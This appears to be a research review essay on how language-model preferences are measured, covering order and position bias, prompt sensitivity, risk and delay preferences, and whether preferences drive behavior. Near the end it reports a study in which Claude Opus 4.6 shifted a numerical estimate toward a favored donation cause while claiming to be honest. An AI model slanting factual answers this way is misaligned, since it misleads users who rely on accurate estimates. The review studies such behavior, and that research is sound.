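An option labeled A usually also comes first, so a model that favors it could be favoring either the letter or the position. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) used exam questions to separate the two. Llama 30B was among the most biased of the 20 models tested. It normally got 53.1 percent of the questions right, but 68.2 percent when every correct answer was at A and 41.2 percent when every correct answer was at D. Shuffling the letters among the positions left most of GPT-3.5-Turbo's bias in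 place, but removing the letters eliminated most of it. The letter therefore mattered more than the position for this model, although other models also had position biases that varied from task to task.

Survey questions have no correct answer that could offset a model's bias toward a particular letter. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put 25 US census questions to 43 models and found a substantial bias toward "A" in all of them. After they averaged over different orders of the options, the answers of models without post-training were close to uniform. This was true even for the question of whether a person had given birth in the past year, to which most people answer no.

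Newer models still have these biases, but to very different degrees. The table converts estimates by Wang and colleagues into the chance that a model picks the first of two equally attractive options. An unbiased model would score 50 percent.

| Model | Reasoning | Questions | Work tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 94% | 99.6% |
| Mistral Large | No | 20% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 16% | 76% |
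| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | 28% | 55% |
| GPT 5.4 | Sometimes | 41% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 41% | 52% |

Some models favor the second question but the first work task, so we can't measure a model's bias once and apply the correction everywhere.

Other studies disagree about how common order effects are, partly because they measure different things. In *PerSo* (2026), 12 of 15 models picked the first of two options between 45 and 58 percent of the time. A rate near 50 percent doesn't rule out order effects, because a model could favor the first option on half the questions and the second on the rest. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) measures the share of items on which a model's choice depends on the order. Across 27 runs, some with models as old as GPT-3.5, that share ranged from 8 to 84 percent, with a median of 40 percent. *CCD-Bench* (2025) calls the position bias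 of 17 models negligible when they choose among ten answers to a dilemma. But when models picked certain kinds of answer, those answers were listed first about 15 percent of the time, compared with the 10 percent expected by chance.

### Does "always A" mean indifference?

Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model answers "A" in both orders because the question gives it no other way to express indifference. GPT-4o took the money in both orders when they raised the $3,000 to $10,000, and took the car in both orders when they lowered the amount to $1,000. They also found that, across many models, averaging over both orders improved how well fitted utilities predicted held-out choices.

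The better fit is evidence for their view. Averaging turns a pair into a tie when the model answers "A" in both orders. If such pairs were scattered at random through the ranking, this would create false ties between outcomes as different as a kayak and an asteroid strike, and the predictions should get worse.

But options can be close without being tied, and a bias can override a weak preference. Let d be the strength of a model's preference for x over y, and let b be its bias toward the first option, both in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of a choice). Then

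$$P(x \mid x\text{ first})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(d+b)}}, \qquad P(x \mid x\text{ second})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(d-b)}}$$

With d at 0.5, an unbiased model picks x 62 percent of the time. The table shows what happens as the bias grows.

| Bias b | x first | x second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| 2 | 92% | 18% | 55% |
| 4 | 99% | 3% | 51% |

Twenty answers would be too few to tell 51 percent from a tie, even though the model prefers x just as much as before. Averaging the two orders would still improve the fit, because one order alone would suggest a near-certain preference for whichever option came first. We would therefore expect the improvement whether "A" expresses indifference or the bias hides a preference.

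Testing more closely spaced sums, as in the small-improvement test, would help to separate these explanations, because different sums can't all be tied with the car. If the model answers "A" in both orders across a wide range of sums, that would suggest either a bias that overrides preferences or a gap in the ranking. The published example has only three sums, so the range could be anywhere from very narrow to almost $9,000 wide.

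Buchanan and Foster asked seven open models to choose between pairs of portfolios, some more closely matched than others, and showed each pair in both orders. The models never picked the same position both times when one portfolio had a higher return and lower risk. They picked the same position for 14 percent of pairs that required a trade-off between return and risk, and for 42 percent of pairs designed to be equally attractive. Position matters most when options are close, as Mazeika and colleagues say, but a constant position bias combined with preferences of different strengths would also produce this gradual rise.

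### When apparent neutrality disappears

In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) tested nine models on 18 dilemmas with no clearly right answer, such as trade-offs at work. They asked each question 20 times in each order and counted the dilemmas on which a model's most common letter was the same in both orders. A model that flipped a fair coin for every answer would match on about six of the 18.

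DeepSeek V4 Flash chose the same letter in both orders on all 18 dilemmas, so averaging over the orders made it look almost perfectly neutral, with a score of 0.06 on a scale where 1 means it always picks the same side. When the researchers accessed the model by a different route and let it reason, it chose the same letter in both orders on only four dilemmas, and its score rose to 0.63. Claude Opus 4.8 did so on 11 dilemmas through Anthropic's subscription software, seven through the API, and four with reasoning enabled.

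If the models had repeated the same letter because they were settled in their indifference, changing the route or allowing reasoning should not have produced such decisive answers. But reasoning could have created preferences that the models did not have before, and Won and colleagues do not treat the reasoned answers as the true ones. Opus's score rose from 0.34 to 0.66 when the researchers changed only the route, then stayed about the same when they enabled reasoning, so reasoning was not the main cause of the change in that model.

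Reasoning doesn't reliably remove position bias either. Buchanan and Foster asked four small open models to explain their thinking before choosing, and the bias grew in all four. Llama 3.1 8B's estimated chance of picking the first of two equally attractive portfolios rose from 54 to 93 percent.

### Fitting position as a separate term

Wang and colleagues randomize the order and estimate the bias together with the scores. In their Bradley-Terry model, the chance of choosing x when it comes first is

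$$P(x \mid x\text{ first})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_x-\theta_y+\alpha)}}$$

where α is the bias toward the first option. With enough answers, this recovers the preference of 0.5 in the earlier example, which simple averaging shrinks toward zero. It can't recover anything from a pair on which the model gives the same letter every time, and it assumes that α is the same for every pair in the set. Buchanan and Foster found that this assumption can fail badly. Qwen 3 8B favored the first portfolio in their main set of pairs, with an α of 0.30, but favored the second in sets drawn at random from the same range, with an average α of −0.99.

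Dividing their estimate of α by the estimated effect of one percentage point of expected return gives roughly how much extra return an option in the less favored position needs to make up for the bias. This is about 4.5 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, which could easily change an investment decision, and about 0.4 for Gemma 4 31B.

Won and colleagues recommend asking every question in both orders and reporting how often the model picks the same letter both times, alongside any measure of how decisive the model is. This would work with either method, and readers could see when an apparent tie might come from a bias.

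### Translations, typing errors and long contexts

Mazeika and colleagues also changed the prompt in ways that should not affect preferences:

- They translated the questions and outcomes into six other languages, including Arabic, Chinese and French.
- They altered capitalization, punctuation and spacing, and added typing errors.
- They reworded the question, for example by asking which option the model would select.
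- They replaced A and B with other labels, such as Red and Blue or 1 and 2.
- They put the question after long records of software engineering work.

The utilities from the different versions were highly correlated for both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The utilities of seven outcomes also barely changed as the researchers added more of the software records. These results are strong evidence that the broad ranking does not depend on one exact prompt.

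A high correlation can still hide many changed choices. If two sets of utilities are jointly normal with correlation r, the share of pairs that they rank in opposite orders is

$$\frac{\arccos(r)}{\pi}$$

At a correlation of 0.95, about 10 percent of pairs would switch order, or more than 12,000 of the 124,750 pairs in the study. Most of these would be close pairs, but exchange rates between lives depend on such small differences. Correlation also doesn't depend on scale, so a new wording could halve every gap between outcomes and the correlation would still be 1. The critic who reworded the questions about terminal illness found that the gaps between nationalities shrank, and a correlation across 500 varied outcomes might not reveal that change.

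Changing the order of the options can alter a model's responses to individual items while barely affecting how often it declines to answer overall. In a safety test reported in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), using a single fixed order changed the overall rate at which the model declined to answer by only 0.21 percentage points, but 7.8 percent of the items switched between an answer and a refusal to choose when the options moved.

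Preferences can also be coherent under each wording but differ between wordings. Buchanan and Foster asked their portfolio questions in three wordings and estimated how heavily each model weighed risk. Gemma 4 31B's weight stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050. Llama 3.1 8B's weight was 0.0091 in the standard wording and 0.0002 in a more compact one. About 98 percent or more of Llama's triples were transitive in every wording, so a transitivity test in any one of them would not have detected the difference.

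Context can matter more than the software records suggest. When Won and colleagues added a typical AI agent's system prompt (a set of general instructions) before the question, the choice rates of Claude Opus 4.8 moved by an average of 17 percentage points and those of Claude Sonnet 5 by 13.

### The case against attributing stable values

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the scale, for example by putting "not at all important" first instead of "very important", and compared answers given as a number with answers given in words. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the answers of different countries.

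The survey questions had four possible answers, so neighboring answers are a third of the scale apart. A shift of 0.114 is equivalent to about one answer in three moving one step in the same direction. A shift of that size is a serious problem for anyone trying to say which country a model resembles. It doesn't show that models are less stable than people, because Khan and colleagues did not give people the same questions in both formats.

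They also had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and asked the models to evaluate the letters. For three of the six cultural traits, rating each letter separately gave significantly different results from comparing two letters, much as people can put a higher price on one option but choose the other. Asking for reasons before the rating also changed the results for three traits. So did telling the model that it was a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach, but this is weaker evidence of instability because these people might reasonably want different things from a letter.

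Khan and colleagues challenged Mazeika and colleagues most directly with a new test of how GPT-4o values lives in 11 countries. The model favored some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but chose "No preference" for every pair when a five-point scale included that option. Khan and colleagues conclude that models' answers are "largely constructed responses to specific elicitation paradigms", although they accept that preferences may be stable in narrower circumstances.

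Mazeika and colleagues defend forced choice on the grounds that a random utility model represents indifference as an even split. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because GPT-4o did not split evenly when it had to take a side. It may have had a weak preference that no longer affected its answers once it could give a neutral one. Its post-training may also have taught it to say that all lives are equal, whatever its other choices imply.

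Researchers could test this by offering the neutral answer with unequal numbers, such as 100 lives in one country and 10 in another. A model that values all lives equally should choose to save the 100. If it still answers "No preference", it is using the neutral answer to avoid the question, and we can learn little from that answer about how it values lives.

### How large a shift matters?

A change of presentation reverses a choice when its effect favors the other option and is larger than the preference. A model that would pick an option 90 percent of the time without position bias prefers it by about 382 Elo points. Of the 20 models that Wang and colleagues tested on questions, only Llama 3.3 70B has a position bias larger than that. A 56 percent preference equals only 42 points, and 18 of the 20 models have a larger bias. A preference this weak can appear in an average over both orders,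 but the less favorable order will usually reverse it.

Claims about amounts are more fragile, because a small change in utility can produce a large change in an exchange rate. With a slope of 0.1, a new wording that changed the utility gap between two groups by 0.1 would change the rate by a factor of 2.7. A claim that a model has a tenfold exchange rate therefore needs much stronger evidence of stability than a claim that it prefers a kayak to a mug.

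Researchers can test both orders of a pair of options but not every possible wording, so they can treat the wordings they try as a sample. Suppose a model's preference for x over y averages 0.5 across ten wordings, on a scale where zero means indifference, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The standard error of the average is about 0.13, so the model clearly prefers x on average. But if the effects of wording are normally distributed, about one new wording in ten would still make it prefer y.

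## Do language models treat risk, delay and framing as people do?

Many of the people who violate expected utility theory do so in the same direction. Psychologists and economists have standard tests for these violations, and researchers have given versions of the tests to language models. The models learned from text written by people, and often about people.

### The human patterns

In a 1979 test of framing, Kahneman and Tversky asked people to imagine that they had received 1,000 and had to choose between a further 500 for sure and a 50 percent chance of a further 1,000. Most took the 500. Another version of the question started with 2,000 and offered a choice between losing 500 for sure and a 50 percent chance of losing 1,000. Most people gambled. Counting the initial money, both versions offer either 1,500 for sure or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000.

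People also tend to dislike losses more than they like equal gains. The usual test of this loss aversion is a bet with an even chance of winning one amount or losing another. Someone who will risk losing $10 only if they could win at least $20 has a loss-aversion coefficient of 2, which is close to many estimates for people.

The economist Maurice Allais described a violation of independence in 1953. Many people prefer $1 million for sure to a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $5 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89 percent chance of $1 million removed from both options, which under independence should not affect what people prefer.

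One explanation is that people don't take probabilities at face value. A common formula for the weight they give to a probability p is

$$w(p)=\exp\left[-\beta(-\ln p)^{\alpha}\right]$$

If α and β are both 1, the weight equals the probability. If α is 0.65 and β is 1, the step from 99 to 100 percent adds about 5 points of weight, while the step from 10 to 11 percent adds less than 1. An extra 1 percent chance of getting nothing therefore matters a great deal when the alternative is a sure million, but very little when both options are unlikely to pay out.

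Researchers can use lists of choices like the ones given to the trainee truck drivers to find a gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that a person finds exactly as good as the gamble. If someone's certainty equivalent for a 50 percent chance of $20 is $8, they are risk averse, because the gamble pays $10 on average. A risk-neutral person's certainty equivalent would be $10.

### Models on the textbook questions

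In 2023, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave GPT-3 problems from cognitive psychology. It did as well as people or better on many of them, but small changes to the problems could make its answers badly wrong. Ross, Kim and Lo's *LLM economicus?* (2024) proposed a more systematic approach, using utility functions to compare how models and people treat inequality, risk, losses and delay.

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put 16 classic questions to 12 models from 2023 and 2024, asking each question 100 times. Six questions tested preferences, and ten tested beliefs, such as the idea that a coin is due to land heads after a run of tails. An answer counted as human-like if it departed from the rational answer in the way people's answers typically do. The table shows how many questions got mainly human-like answers from the four strongest models, and how many got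 mainly rational ones.

| Model | Human-like, of 6 preference questions | Rational, of 10 belief questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

More advanced models gave more rational answers to questions about beliefs but more human-like answers to questions about preferences. Claude 2 gave mainly human-like answers to only one preference question, while Claude 3 Opus did so for four. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback could be partly responsible. These models are all old now, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

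The framing question is also a weak test of a model's coherence. The sure option and the gamble have the same average payoff, so a risk-neutral chooser is indifferent between them in both versions and can give the human-like answers without contradiction. Bini and colleagues count only choosing the sure option in both versions as rational. They classify gambling both times as "other", although a chooser who enjoys risk could do that with a single utility function. Making the sure option worth 50 more in both versions would improve the test, because a risk-neutral chooser would then have to take it each time.

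### Preference or memory?

Questions that test how people treat risk, delay and framing appear in many textbooks, usually followed by the answer most people give. A model that gives the same answer may share the preference, or it may be reproducing text from its training data.

One of Bini and colleagues' attempts to remove the biases suggests that they come from memorized text. Telling the models to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility made their answers slightly more rational. The researchers then added a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and told the models to avoid the mistakes it described. On the three questions used for this test, rational answers fell by about 29 percent and human-like answers rose by about 20 percent. The researchers attribute this to information overload, but a four-step guide to calculating expected utility, which also made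 the prompt much longer, failed to help without causing a similar drop. The summary may have made the prompt look more like textbooks in which the human answer comes next.

Models can also misapply terms from this research. In an example from *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model chose between 20 cents in four weeks and a smaller or equal amount in one week. It took the earlier payment until that amount fell to 16 cents, and explained that people often show "hyperbolic discounting" in such choices. But the two dates never changed, and anyone who discounts the future at all will switch once the earlier payment is small enough, so the pattern is not evidence of hyperbolic discounting.

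Memorization can't be the whole explanation. The belief questions are famous too, yet the stronger models mostly answered them correctly rather than as people do. Bini and colleagues also showed six models price charts for 1,000 real stocks and asked how much to invest in each. People invest more when the eye-catching parts of a chart show gains. This effect was stronger in the larger models, and the models are unlikely to have memorized answers for 1,000 charts.

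The best way to prevent a model from answering from memory is to change a problem's numbers and story but keep its structure. Tak and colleagues did this with Qwen3-4B in reasoning mode, and the human patterns largely disappeared. The model switched sharply from the sure amount to the gamble when the gamble's average payoff became the larger of the two. It weighted probabilities close to their face value, so its weights would not produce the Allais pattern, and it showed little loss aversion. It did avoid unknown odds, as people do. However, it refused every gamble when prompted to feel even mild fear, so these results describe its behavior under a neutral prompt.

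### Risk aversion in immediate answers

Buchanan and Foster's portfolio questions have no famous answers to remember. They assume that a model values a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent, as

$$V=\mu-\beta(\sigma^2+\mu^2)$$

A positive β indicates risk aversion. (This β is unrelated to the one in the formula for probability weights.) All twelve models had a positive β, ranging from about 0.003 for the Qwen 3 models to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B.

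Buchanan and Foster also mapped the preferences of six of the open models. They compared many portfolios to one with a return of 10 percent and a standard deviation of 30 percent, and read the probability of each label directly. After they corrected for position, the portfolios that a model was as likely to choose as this one formed an indifference curve. All six curves slope upward, so the models accept more risk only for a higher return. If the standard deviation rises to 40 percent, the formula implies that Qwen 3 14B needs a return of about 12 percent to be indifferent, while Gemma 2 9B needs about 17 percent.

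The strength of these preferences depends on which other options are available. Adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse than the other two changed the odds of choosing one of those two over the other, which should not happen if each portfolio has a fixed value. Buchanan and Foster's index of this effect runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means no change. Gemma 4 31B had the lowest score, 0.12, meaning the odds changed by a factor of about 15. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest, 0.92, meaning they changed by about 17 percent.

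The index makes Llama look much more consistent than Gemma because it penalizes decisive models. One percentage point of return affects Gemma's log-odds about 40 times as much as Llama's. Measured in returns, the extra portfolio shifted Gemma's preference by roughly 2 percentage points and Llama's by roughly 4.

Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama 3.1 8B toward two chosen values of β, one nearly risk neutral and one more cautious, and its choices closely matched the target each time. A model's default attitude to risk is therefore easy to replace. The default may also be specific to this task, because the prompt did not let the model calculate and investors are usually advised to be cautious.

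### Newer models follow the average

Most of the 2026 models in a broader study were close to risk neutral. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave models a choice between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a sure amount of 5 to 15 tokens. The tokens were part of a game and had no stated use. The sure amount rose one token at a time, so a model that chooses the gamble over a sure 9 tokens but takes a sure 10 has a measured certainty equivalent of about 9.5, which counts as risk neutral. The full-size GPT models moved steadily toward this figure. GPT-4.1's certainty equivalent was 7.57, GPT-5.1's was 9.29 and GPT-5.6's was 9.49.

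Newer models were also more stable. The researchers tried 68 changes to the prompt, some that only reworded it and some that added an irrelevant or unimportant detail. After they set aside the most extreme fifth of the results, the certainty equivalents of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 varied by less than 0.01 tokens. Those of Claude Opus 5 varied by about 0.9. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the most stable, but higher numbers in its table mean less stability.)

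Mikaelson and colleagues think the two trends have the same cause. A model that calculates the gamble's average payoff and compares it with the sure amount will be risk neutral and give the same answer however the question is worded. In support of this, older models were closer to risk neutral when they wrote out their reasoning or saw all the sure amounts at once, both of which make the calculation easier.

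But older models could already do the calculation. The researchers had two other language models analyze the written explanations for choices in realistic scenarios, such as planting an experimental crop or a traditional one. When models chose the option with the lower average, most of them still stated the averages in at least 93 percent of cases, usually correctly. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 did so less often, but so did the much newer GPT-5.6. The main change was that newer models less often chose the lower average because of details in the scenario. When models chose the option with the higher average, 35 percent of GPT-4o's explanations never discussed the scenario, compared with 93 percent of GPT-5.6's.

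### When models are cautious

Models that are risk neutral about tokens can still be risk averse about large sums of money. In another test, the gamble paid either half or one and a half times its average, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk neutral at $10, but at $10 million it would give up about 8 percent of the average to avoid the risk. For Claude Sonnet 5, that share rose from 10 to 24 percent over the same range. Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed within 4 percent of risk neutral at every amount.

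A single utility function can produce this pattern, though Mikaelson and colleagues call it inconsistency across stakes. Someone with $6 million in savings who values wealth by its logarithm would be almost risk-neutral at $10 and would give up about 8 percent at $10 million, as GPT-5.6 Sol does. Sonnet 5's caution about small sums is harder to explain, because a person with the same kind of utility function would give up 10 percent on the $10 gamble only if they owned about $3.

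Some models were also more cautious when playing for a human than for themselves. Kimi K3's certainty equivalent was 9.60 tokens for itself and 7.76 for a human, and Opus 5's was 9.10 and 7.98. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no difference between the two cases.

Claude Opus 5.5 refused so many questions that the researchers left it out of the main analysis. The paper describes these refusals as more extreme risk aversion, but refusing to answer is different from choosing the safe option. On a question about its own autonomy, the model refused 89 percent of the time when the prompt described the gamble first and 1 percent of the time when the sure option came first. A safety filter that reacts to wording would be a simpler explanation than risk aversion.

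A model's level of caution could vary between tasks while its rank among other models stayed the same. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, tested six models on flying a drone in wind, deciding how urgently patients needed care, and investing. In each trial, a model rated how risky the situation was and then chose an action from a range between cautious and bold. The researchers compared how bold the models were at the same level of perceived risk.

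Five of the models ranked in the same order in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the least cautious in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. Sun and colleagues left out Grok 4 and report perfect agreement between the rankings, a coefficient of 1.00. With all six models, the coefficient would be about 0.62, which is not statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Stable differences between models are plausible, but leaving out the exception after seeing the results is not justified, and six models are too few to settle the question.

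### Is computing an answer the same as having a preference?

Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that the stability of newer models comes from a procedure rather than from a lasting attitude to risk, because even a pocket calculator could give perfectly coherent answers by comparing a gamble's average payoff with a sure amount.

By definition, preferences can be coherent whatever procedure produces them. A person who always chooses the gamble with the highest average payoff has a ranking of gambles that we can use to predict their choices. But if the person wants something for a purpose, their choices should also depend on that purpose. Suppose a patient needs 10 doses of a drug to be cured, and fewer doses do nothing. Ten doses for sure are better than an even chance of 22 or none, even though the gamble averages 11 doses. Someone who takes the gamble for its higher average is ignoring what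 the doses are for.

The token game can't reveal this difference because the tokens have no use. The realistic scenarios are more informative. When the prompt stated a definite consequence of a bad result, such as a bridge closing or the authorities seizing a bank, models could be cautious and still remain very stable when the researchers changed the wording. They were less stable when a bad result only meant less revenue or fewer trips. Mikaelson and colleagues tentatively conclude that stability depends on whether the scenario makes one rule clearly appropriate, even if that rule isn't to follow the average.

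Opus 5 often calculated a gamble's average outcome and then gave reasons not to base its choice on it. In one scenario, it could make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or take an even chance of making 80 or 10. It noted that the gamble averaged 45 but chose 14, explaining that human oversight could catch its errors. Gemini 3.8 Flash, offered a sure 34 instead of 14, took the gamble because 45 was higher. Opus 5's answer looks more like a considered preference, but it may have learned that answer in training, and a model's explanation doesn't always give the real cause of its choice.

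### Money now or money later

Economists use two main formulas for the present value of an amount A that arrives after a delay t:

$$V_{\text{exponential}}=A e^{-rt} \qquad V_{\text{hyperbolic}}=\frac{A}{1+kt}$$

The numbers r and k measure impatience. For an exponential discounter, a reward loses the same share of its value with each extra day of delay, while for a hyperbolic discounter it loses a larger share at first and a smaller share later. Hyperbolic discounting can therefore reverse a preference between two rewards as their dates get closer to the present.

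Suppose someone with a k of 0.013 per day can have $100 on one date or $120 thirty days later.

| Days until the $100 | Present value of $100 | Present value of $120 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | $46.10 | $46.90 | $120 |
| 30 | $71.90 | $67.40 | $100 |
| 0 | $100.00 | $86.30 | $100 |

This person plans to wait for the $120 but changes their mind about 73 days before the $100 is due. An exponential discounter never switches, because the ratio between the two values is the same on every date.

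Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the amount that a model valued as much as $1,000 now. If that amount is $1,500 after a year, for example, the model values a dollar in a year at 67 cents today. GPT-4o's valuations fitted a hyperbolic curve closely and an exponential curve poorly. The valuations of more capable models tended to be closer to hyperbolic, although the researchers left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve.

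Mazeika and colleagues call this result "highly significant". They argue that hyperbolic discounting puts more weight on distant outcomes than exponential discounting does, so these models must care considerably about the future. But hyperbolic discounting is sure to do this only if the two curves agree at some earlier date. If a dollar in a year is worth 50 cents on both curves, a dollar in five years is worth 17 cents on the hyperbolic curve and 3 cents on the exponential one. Without that agreement, the order can reverse. A hyperbolic discounter with a k of 1 per month values a dollar in five years at less than 2 cents, while an exponential discounter who loses 1 percent a month values it at 55 cents. To know how much a model cares about the future, we need to know how much it values delayed outcomes as well as the shape of its discount curve.

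The curve could also come from something other than impatience. Suppose a chooser doesn't mind waiting but thinks the promise of payment may fail at some constant rate, h. The chance of being paid after a delay t is then exponential, $e^{-ht}$. If the chooser is unsure of the rate and considers high rates less likely than low ones, according to an exponential distribution with mean k, the overall chance of payment is

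$$\int_0^\infty e^{-ht}\,\frac{1}{k}e^{-h/k}\,dh=\frac{1}{1+kt}$$

This is exactly the hyperbolic formula, even though the chooser is only maximizing the average payment. Such a chooser need not change their mind as the dates approach, because each day the promise holds is evidence that it is reliable.

The test can't show whether a model would switch its choice if both payments were delayed, because one option always pays immediately. A better test would keep the time between the two payments the same and move both dates later. Researchers could offer $1,000 now or $1,200 in six months, and then $1,000 in two years or $1,200 in two and a half. They could also state that both payments are guaranteed, so that doubts about being paid affect the choice less.

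### Are models more patient than people?

Early results suggested that models were less patient than people. In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) found that GPT-3.5 preferred earlier payment regardless of the amounts. GPT-4 weighed the amounts against the delay but still discounted the future much more steeply than people do. Both models were more patient in languages such as German and Mandarin, which mark the future tense less strongly than English. Asking the models to explain their decisions narrowed the gap with people but didn't close it.

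*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite using a standard questionnaire. The models' values of k were below 0.005, between an eighth and a third of the human figure of about 0.013. At 0.005, the chooser in the earlier example would wait for the $120 on every date. Writing out reasoning made a model with 4 billion parameters less patient but one with 8 billion more patient. The two studies used different models and questions, so they don't show that models in general have become more patient.

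A low k is also ambiguous, because a model that ignores the dates and always picks the larger sum will look extremely patient. Rios-Sialer and colleagues checked whether models understood the role of time by adding a deadline to a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. When the deadline was between one and five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B still chose the larger sum about half the time, depending mainly on where that option appeared in the prompt. Only leading models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models, chose the $20,000 at least 95 percent of the time.

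Qwen3-4B seems to have an internal signal that affects these choices. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found a direction in its hidden states that separates short-term from long-term options. Pushing the hidden states along that direction at one layer multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. This intervention changed the model's answers, whereas Mazeika and colleagues' probes only read a signal. The model could therefore really lean toward the long term and still fail to work out which payment would arrive before the deadline.

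## Do measured preferences guide what models do?

Some researchers think that language models rank outcomes consistently without wanting the ones they rank highest, just as a judge at a dog show can rank fifty dogs without wanting to take any of them home. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman accept that a model's choices between outcomes form a coherent ranking, but argue that this doesn't show that the top-ranked outcomes motivate the model. People usually work harder to get something they want. If models don't, a disturbing ranking, such as one that puts some nationalities above others, may matter much less for safety than it seems to.

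### Rewarding good work with a preferred outcome

Zhou and Ackerman started from utilities they had fitted to the choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. These utilities predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices on average. The models chose between outcomes that involved saving people of different religions or from different countries, saving animals of different species, and adopting various policies.

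Each model then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. The model did every task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. Three language models judged the two pieces without seeing the promises, and the majority decided which was better.

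Across 8,400 pairs, the work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, excluding ties. The margin of error runs from 48.7 to 53.6 percent, so the small lead over 50 percent could easily be chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement.

The researchers also changed other parts of the prompt to check that the models could do better and that the judges would notice.

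| Change to the prompt | Compared with | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for the best possible work | No plea | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" essayist, translator, etc. | "You are a skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No stated outcome | 40.5% |

The plea for effort improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations. It also lengthened essays by about 17 words and reports on technical failures by about 66. The judges tended to favor longer pieces, so the 76.8 percent may partly reflect length. But the preferred outcomes did not reliably change length or any other measured feature.

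### Is a promised donation a fair test?

The plea is very different from the promise because it is an instruction, and developers train models to follow instructions. The improvement after the plea shows that the models could do better, but not that a preference for winning caused it.

A better reward may also have made no difference because effort is no burden to a model, but this explanation doesn't fit the other results. If effort were no burden, a model would have no reason to hold back for a small reward, and could try equally hard to save 60 pandas and 1,000 people. However, the plea improved the models' work, so they were not already doing their best. Even a promise to save 1,000 lives did not produce better work than a competition with no stated outcome.

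The models might not believe that the sponsor exists. Zhou and Ackerman point out that harmful outcomes lowered the quality of the work, even after they removed refusals. This shows that the models considered the outcome in the prompt. It is weaker evidence that the models believed the promise, because post-training could teach a model to do poor work for any project that sounds harmful.

A promised donation does affect some kinds of answers. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user asked for the most accurate estimate but also mentioned a bet with a friend. In one version, the bet would send a donation to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. The other version swapped the causes. The threshold was the model's median estimate when the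 prompt didn't mention a bet, so a model that ignored the bet would give estimates that favored the good cause about half the time.

Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave estimates that supported the good cause about 90 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for GPT-5.6. In one run, an estimate below 40 million spots would support the good cause. Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and kept revising its assumptions until it reached 36 million, while repeatedly stating that its estimate was honest.

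The bet gives the model a specific number to stay above or below, while the competition only gives it a reason to write better. A model may be able to favor an outcome by choosing one answer over another, but not by writing a better essay. The models also differed, because Zhou and Ackerman could not afford to test the latest frontier models.

The bet doesn't show that a model's own ranking has any influence, because nearly everyone would choose a good cause over a bad one. The effect was also about as strong when the only consequence was that the user and the friend might have to run 200 meters naked. An experiment that combined the two designs could settle this. One side of the threshold would fund an outcome from the top third of the model's ranking, and the other would fund one from the bottom third.

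### Advice, refusals and test scores

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, compares models' preferences with several kinds of behavior. The researchers asked five leading models, which they do not name, to choose between every pair of 72 possible donation recipients and to rank 36 of the recipients directly. The rankings derived from the pairwise choices and the direct rankings had correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

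In separate prompts, a simulated user asked which of two recipients to donate to. The models' advice closely matched their preferences, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When the user had $100,000 to divide among the 36 recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

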